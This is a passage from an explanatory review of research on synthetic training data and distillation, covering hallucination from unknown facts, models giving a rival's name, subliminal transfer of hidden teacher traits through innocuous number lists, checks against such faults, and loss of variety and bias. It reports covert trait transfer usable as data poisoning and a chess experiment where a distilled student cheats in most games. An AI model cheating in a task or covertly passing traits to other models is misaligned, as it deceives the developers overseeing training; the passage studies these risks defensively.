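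The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes over the data, when its test results were best, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. The damage came with longer training, and a simple equation fitted it well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the facts in the set are unknown, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The measured accuracy of a model trained on such a set fell from 43.0 percent at the best stopping point to 38.8 percent after 50 passes.

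Training only on unknown facts did the most damage, making the model worse at using knowledge it already had. Accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question not in the training set, though by less.

A finding by Kang and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, helps explain this. When a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, its response resembles the responses it was trained to give to questions it couldn't answer. If those were confident names and dates, it produces more of them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports Sun and colleagues' finding that newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

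The same mechanism suggests a remedy, which is to use examples that admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues took the set with half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. As a share of all questions, the results were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
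|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The remedy removed more than half of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. It also made longer training much less harmful.

A model trained on facts it sometimes got right scored higher overall (43.6 percent) than one trained only on facts it always got right (40.5 percent).

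The study used one model and answers of a few words. It also trained for fifty passes over the data, while most developers make one to three, so ordinary fine-tuning probably does less damage than these figures suggest. Still, the risk seems real enough that Meta, according to Gekhman and colleagues, matched its instruction data for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

Distillation makes the problem harder to spot. A strong teacher's answers can contain facts that its student hasn't learned, so even a dataset with no errors can train the student to guess.

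### Models that give another model's name

Student models sometimes claim to be a different company's model. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. According to the paper, this suggests that text from these companies' models is common in fine-tuning data.

Text on the web is another possible source, as Karpathy suggested for Falcon. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists early cases, including a version of Google's Gemini that claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when someone asked in Chinese. Google is unlikely to have used Wenxin as a teacher, so Chinese web pages about chatbots are a more plausible explanation.

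Developers can use a few examples to correct the name a model gives for itself, as JetBrains did for Mellum 2. A model that gives the right name may therefore still have learned from a rival. Many users reported that the Chinese model Kimi introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude, but it no longer does, according to RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026).

Even models that name the right developer have little information about which model they are. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the newest Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt. They identified their family but not their size or version.

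### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe the best-known experiment, which works like this:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 693, 738, 556.
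3. A program removes any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student becomes more likely to answer "owl". The size of the effect depends heavily on the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a replication in which students named owls in 9 percent of answers and the colour crimson in 65 percent. When the system prompt told the teacher to hate owls or crimson, the figures were 0 and 3 percent.

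*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that this is a form of context distillation, the method Askell and colleagues used to train a prompt into a model's weights. They did it on purpose with ordinary text, whereas here the prompt's effect passes to the student even though the text consists only of numbers.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift because that helps it predict those numbers. When someone asks about animals, the shift also makes "owl" more probable. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. The theory also predicted which animal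 preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the corresponding direction to the model's activations didn't change its preferences, and students didn't learn those preferences either.

Researchers still disagree about where in the numbers the signal lies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to write first. Small Pythia models still showed 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so for them much of the signal lay in which numbers the teacher favoured. But *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal.

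### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under simplified conditions, imitating a teacher moves the student towards that teacher, whatever the data are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the argument.

Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and one small training step, Δ, gives the teacher its trait. For an input x, let J(x) describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

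s = η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two:

Δ · s = η · ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction, even if x is a list of numbers. If the teacher's step made "owl" more probable, the student's step will do the same or have no effect. If the two models had started out different, J(x) would not be the same for both, so the result would no longer be a square and could be negative.

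For example, in one small experiment, a teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has extra outputs that nobody trains. A student network with the same starting parameters as the teacher learns only to match those extra outputs on random noise. Afterwards, the student recognises digits far better than chance, although its training included no digits.

The proof covers a single small step and gives no minimum size for the effect. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from the digit experiment that the two models' training directions stay aligned over many steps.

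### How far the effect reaches

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original number experiment worked between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Alpaca and UltraLLaMA were unlikely to pick up traits this way because their teachers came from a different family. Beam is closer to the case that worked, because Reflection trained its teachers and the final student from the same midtrained model.

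Whether the two models share a starting point may matter less when the training data are ordinary sentences. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment about places and public figures can, under some conditions, pass between model families through normal-looking text.

The effect can also depend heavily on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves. When they used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the student named wolves up to 50.4 percent of the time. When they left that prompt out of testing, the rate was at most about 13 percent, compared with 8.9 percent before training. With a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9 percent.

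Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead. However, both teams used about 10,000 examples, and training all the weights can also transfer a trait with far more data and a suitable learning rate.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that more kinds of traits can pass from teacher to student. One teacher had learned to count letters, and training a student on its answers to unrelated requests raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. Another teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5 percent of such requests and never for requests with men's names. In a chess environment that allowed cheating, a student of a cheating teacher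 tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. A company can use these probabilities when it distills its own models, but a rival with only the published answers can't.

A student may also end up with a trait its teacher didn't have. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes prefers something similar to what its teacher prefers, such as a related colour. A test for the teacher's exact preference could miss this.

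### Which checks catch which faults

No single check covers all these problems:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying answers with tests or known solutions | Wrong results in mathematics and code | True facts that the student doesn't know |
| Filtering the text | Another company's name and stock phrases | Traits with no visible sign in the text |
| Testing what the student knows | Facts that would teach it to guess | Mistakes the student already makes |
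| Using a judge from another model family | Favouritism towards the teacher's style | Errors common to both families |
| Sampling answers from the student | Unfamiliar facts in a teacher's answers | The student's own errors |

Verification is the most reliable check where it applies, but it offers little protection against subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the example of a politically biased model that writes code or mathematics to train another model. Even if every solution were correct and free of political content, the bias could still pass to a student with the same starting parameters.

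Searching the whole dataset for a hidden influence may work better than filtering individual examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a search for the system prompt that best predicts the data. In theory, if a prompted teacher wrote the dataset, a perfect search would recover the original prompt, including any mention of owls, but real searches are imperfect and work from limited samples.

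A judge model can also pass on traits, even if it writes none of the training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores can transfer a trait during reinforcement learning, though only in some of the settings tested. This and the preference leakage that Li, Sun and colleagues measured are both reasons to use a judge from a different family. Doing so may not remove the risk entirely, because traits can sometimes transfer between models that don't share a starting point.

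Training a student on its own answers avoids exposing it to unfamiliar facts. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers from either a pretrained model or a version of it that could look things up. The model trained on the looked-up answers was less accurate, probably because those answers contained facts it didn't know.

However, it matters who scores those answers. In the last stage of Beam's training, the student writes the text and a teacher's predictions are used to correct it at every token. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes an advantage of this method. The correction depends on the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, so it is exactly zero once the two models agree. If the student were trained on answers sampled from the teacher, chance differences between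 samples would keep changing it even then. But until the models agree, the student is still learning to match the teacher, including in any traits the developer hasn't noticed.

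## Does synthetic training data make assistants more alike and more biased?

Training on answers from a single model makes an assistant's answers less varied than training on answers from several models or from people. Preference training also makes them less varied, partly because people like familiar text. There is less evidence that synthetic data makes different companies' assistants resemble one another, or that it makes them less fair.

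### How researchers measure variety and bias

To measure how varied one model's answers are, researchers give it the same request many times and compare the results. An embedding program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A simple score for variety is

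V = 1 − average similarity of all pairs of answers

Researchers can also label the main idea of each answer and calculate the effective number of ideas:

N = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of answers that use idea i. If half the answers compare time to a river and half to a thief, N is 2. If 90 percent use the river and 10 percent the thief, N is about 1.4.

Comparing answers from different models shows how similar the models are. The result can differ from that of comparing one model's answers with each other, because two assistants might each repeat a single joke but not the same one. Bias needs a separate test of how well an assistant serves different groups of people, or how it portrays them, because an assistant could write very varied stories in which every engineer is a man.

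### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied the first two kinds of sameness in more than 70 models. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

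These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request normally are. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but in most of those pairs the two answers were to different requests. Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

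The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to form two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver. But when Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2 percent used a river and only 3.3 percent used weaving. Fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI used a river 80.5 percent of the time. Most answers therefore shared one idea, and the rest were spread across many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

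Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a hundred people might well choose that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues mention synthetic data and shared sources of training data as possible reasons why different models agree. They did not test either explanation, so their results can't show that synthetic data is responsible.

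### Where variety disappears during training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared published versions of Olmo 3 7B from each stage of training, using 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Version | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
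|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models. The Instruct version drew on more sources and lost less variety in SFT, even though it was trained starting from the Think version's SFT checkpoint. This fits the idea that learning from only a few teachers narrows a student's answers. But the two datasets also differ in content and format, and the researchers did not vary the number of teachers on its own.

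Some of the lost variety came from the base model's mistakes, so losing it was an improvement. On one programming test, less than 10 percent of the lost variety was among correct answers, compared with 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97 percent of comparisons, but their stories were much more alike. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied at the same time, so counting different words would not have revealed that its stories had become more similar.

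*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety in OLMo 2 7B's output fell after SFT, again after preference training and again after reinforcement learning. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models varied their settings, characters and plots more than smaller ones did, but after post-training the pattern generally reversed.

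Comparisons like these show when variety falls, but not whether it matters who wrote the examples. Springer and colleagues got closer to a cause by running SFT themselves. They found that training on more examples led to less varied answers. They think the examples cover a narrower range of ideas than the pretraining text, and that the model learns that narrower range along with the desired style.

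SFT doesn't have to reduce variety, since its loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of answers in the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more varied than the target data before SFT and others' are less varied, and that SFT can correct either error. The variety of a model's answers after SFT therefore depends on how varied the examples are.

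### The same questions answered by people and by models

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) isolated the effect of synthetic answers more directly than the other studies. They took Dolly, a set of 15,000 questions and answers written by people, and generated new answers to the same questions, using Llama 3.1 alone and then a mixture of four models. They then fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the different sets.

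People's answers varied more in wording than the models' answers, scoring 89.2 out of 100 against 79.6. They varied only slightly more in meaning, scoring 0.971 against 0.951 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' answers were about three times as long, which may explain some of the difference in wording.

The table shows fine-tuning results for teachers about the same size as the student. Perplexity here is higher when the original Llama assigns lower probability to the fine-tuned model's answers. Self-preference is how much a model acting as judge favours its own news summaries over others, with zero meaning no preference.

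| Training answers | Perplexity, 8B | Perplexity, 70B | Self-preference, 8B | Self-preference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.159 | 0.126 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Training on Llama's own answers made the models slightly more predictable, while the mixture made them slightly less so. Human answers had a far larger effect. Unusual wording and mistakes both raise perplexity, so a higher score isn't always an improvement. The mixture also combines different styles and safety behaviors, and Schaffelder and Gatt caution that they can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of variety itself.

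### People's taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a cause that doesn't involve synthetic data. They argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias, and that preference training strengthens this bias.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to answers that a base model considered more probable. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the reward as

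r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log p_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, p_ref is the starting model's probability for it and α is the strength of the bias. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. When this reward goes into the exact solution for preference training, the result is

p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the starting model tells the first 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. If γ is 2, training raises the odds of the first joke from 3:1 to 9:1, so the model tells it 90 percent of the time. The size of γ in practice is uncertain, partly because the researchers estimated α from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

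Raters' taste can also narrow a model's answers through synthetic data. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety in SFT, before its own preference training began, so raters' taste can't have caused that loss directly. But if preference training had already narrowed its teachers' answers, Olmo 3 Think would have learned from that narrower range.

The method that gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name is a prompt. Instead of requesting one joke, the user asks for five, each with its probability. The single most likely joke is always the same one, but the most likely list contains several. These are the variety scores, averaged across models, where higher means more varied:

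| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

So asking for several answers produced most of the gain, and the probabilities added a little more. Human raters agreed that the method made the results more varied. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all the answers.

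Simply rewording the prompt can help too. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea appeared in about 35 percent of the answers the researchers could classify, down from 48 percent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

Post-trained models can evidently still give a wider range of answers than they usually do. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that prompting alone can't restore variety, but they had only tested removing the written-out reasoning. In Springer's story experiment, asking for several different stories at once did increase variety, although the post-trained models remained less varied than their base models.

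### How a narrow model can become a biased one

The same sharpening can turn a common association into a near-certainty. In an invented example, a base model makes the engineer in a story a man 70 percent of the time. With γ at 2, preference training raises this to 84 percent. If a student copies those stories exactly and then goes through the same sharpening, the figure becomes 97 percent. A bias could therefore grow from teacher to student without anyone preferring stories about men.

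*Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) studies how synthetic data affects gender and cultural bias by fine-tuning models on mixtures of real and synthetic data. It traces the effects to three mismatches. The models' answers to questions about values differ from those of people in the relevant cultures, the generated data represents some groups differently from others, and generated text differs from real text. Adding more synthetic examples about a culture won't necessarily help if the model generating them misrepresents that culture's values.

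Loss of variety also matters on questions where people disagree. On prompts from PRISM, which includes contested topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measure can't identify which views disappeared. A model could lose much of its variety and still represent the main positions, or keep most of it and drop a minority's view.

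Judge models may add to the problem. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each item. Reward models and judge models agreed less well with the average human judgement on items where people disagreed. If developers use these models' scores to choose training data, they may discard answers that many people would have liked.

Judges can also be biased against human writing. Before fine-tuning, both of Schaffelder and Gatt's Llama models strongly preferred machine-written news summaries to human ones. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum, the preference was 0.56 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. Fine-tuning on human answers removed the preference in the smaller model but only reduced it to 0.50 in the larger. Fine-tuning on synthetic data reduced it less, or hardly at all, but never increased it.

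Simulated users also determine whom an assistant learns to serve. If they mostly write fluent, polite English, the assistant gets little practice with dialects or with people who are still learning the language. Using several simulators may not help much, since Mehri and colleagues found that many of their 24 simulators behaved similarly. They also cite studies in which tests with simulated users hid differences between demographic groups.

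The Dutch version of UltraChat shows how such gaps can arise even in a project that tries to avoid them. Vanroy's nine personas included a language learner who uses simple words and sometimes makes mistakes. But GPT-4 invented the mistakes, and real learners of Dutch may make different ones. A filter then removed every conversation that contained non-Latin characters, which would exclude a learner who quoted a word in Arabic or Greek. The opening messages also came from the English dataset, so their subjects reflect the questions ChatGPT generated in English.

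Human-written data also has biases. InstructGPT's examples were almost entirely in English, and most of OpenAssistant's contributors were male. A fair comparison would train the same model separately on human and synthetic answers to the same questions, then test both versions with different groups of people. Schaffelder and Gatt did the first part but tested for self-preference and safety, not for bias between dialects, cultures or political views. So it is unclear whether synthetic conversations make assistants less fair than human ones do.

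### Model collapse

A more dramatic worry is that variety will keep shrinking as models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models repeatedly fine-tuned on their own outputs gradually got worse at predicting human text, and that rare kinds of text disappeared first. This is known as model collapse, though Schaffelder and Gatt note that researchers define the term in different ways.

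A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how this can happen. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate their average and variance, and use these to define the next generation's curve. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The numbers always lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so each fit underestimates the variance a little. The expected variance v after t generations is

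v_t = v_0 · (1 − 1/100)^t

The variance falls by 1 percent each generation and reaches about 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations. Values far from the average are affected most. If the average stays the same, the chance of a value at least three original standard deviations from it falls from about 1 in 370 to less than 1 in a million. Language models could lose a rare dialect or an unusual opinion in the same way.

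This calculation assumes that each generation throws away all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse is avoidable if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. In the bell-curve example, suppose each generation adds 100 new numbers to everything collected so far and fits the curve to the whole set. The expected loss at generation t is then

1 / (100 · t²)

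of the current variance. That is 1 percent at first, 0.25 percent in the second generation and 0.01 percent in the tenth. The losses shrink so fast that the expected variance never falls below 98 percent of its original value, however many generations follow.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues later argued that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier result, because errors can stay below a limit without ever falling to the level that real data alone would allow. Whether that counts as collapse depends on how collapse is defined.

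Neither side's theory closely matches how developers post-train assistants. Developers usually start from a base model trained largely on human text, often use real people's requests, and select the teacher's answers with tests or judges. These practices make runaway collapse less likely, but selection can still narrow the data, for example when a judge always picks answers in the same style.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

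Mixing human answers into the training data is the remedy with the strongest support. In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment, training on human answers changed predictability and self-preference far more than training on any synthetic set did. But it also weakened the models' safety training and lowered the quality of their answers. These models were trained on human answers alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much a small share of human answers would help.

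Using several teachers helped less in the same study, but it also led the 70-billion-parameter student to give more answers that were both harmful and well written as the teachers in the mixture got larger. The Olmo comparison suggests that broader data may only delay the loss of variety, since the Think and Instruct versions ended with 38 and 34 percent of the base model's variety.

Opening messages from real users bring in subjects and phrasing that a model might not invent. Starting conversations with these messages made the trained assistant more helpful in the Berkeley experiment with simulated users, but the team did not measure whether its answers became more varied.

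The evidence for personas is weaker. Adding them to real opening messages made little difference in the Berkeley experiment, and the Dutch project did not test their effect. Different personas also add little variety if the same model plays them all in much the same way.

Prompting the teacher for more varied material may be an easy way to improve synthetic data. *Verbalized Sampling* tested this with 1,000 mathematics questions written by GPT-4.1 and worked answers from another model. A small Qwen3 base model averaged 40.7 percent on three mathematics tests before training. Fine-tuning on questions requested one at a time lowered its average to 34.5 percent. Fine-tuning on questions requested five at a time raised it to 42.1 percent, and also asking GPT-4.1 for the probability of each question raised it to 45.5 percent. So whether synthetic data helps or harms a student model can depend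 on how varied the questions are.

Springer and colleagues tried to protect variety during training instead. They put a short plan describing the topic and content before each pretraining document, so the model learned to write a plan and then a text that fits it. During SFT, they left the plan out of the loss, so the model learned how to answer without being trained to choose the examples' topics. With this method, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85 percent of the gap in story variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. But the method requires annotated documents during pretraining, so developers can't simply apply it to an existing base model.
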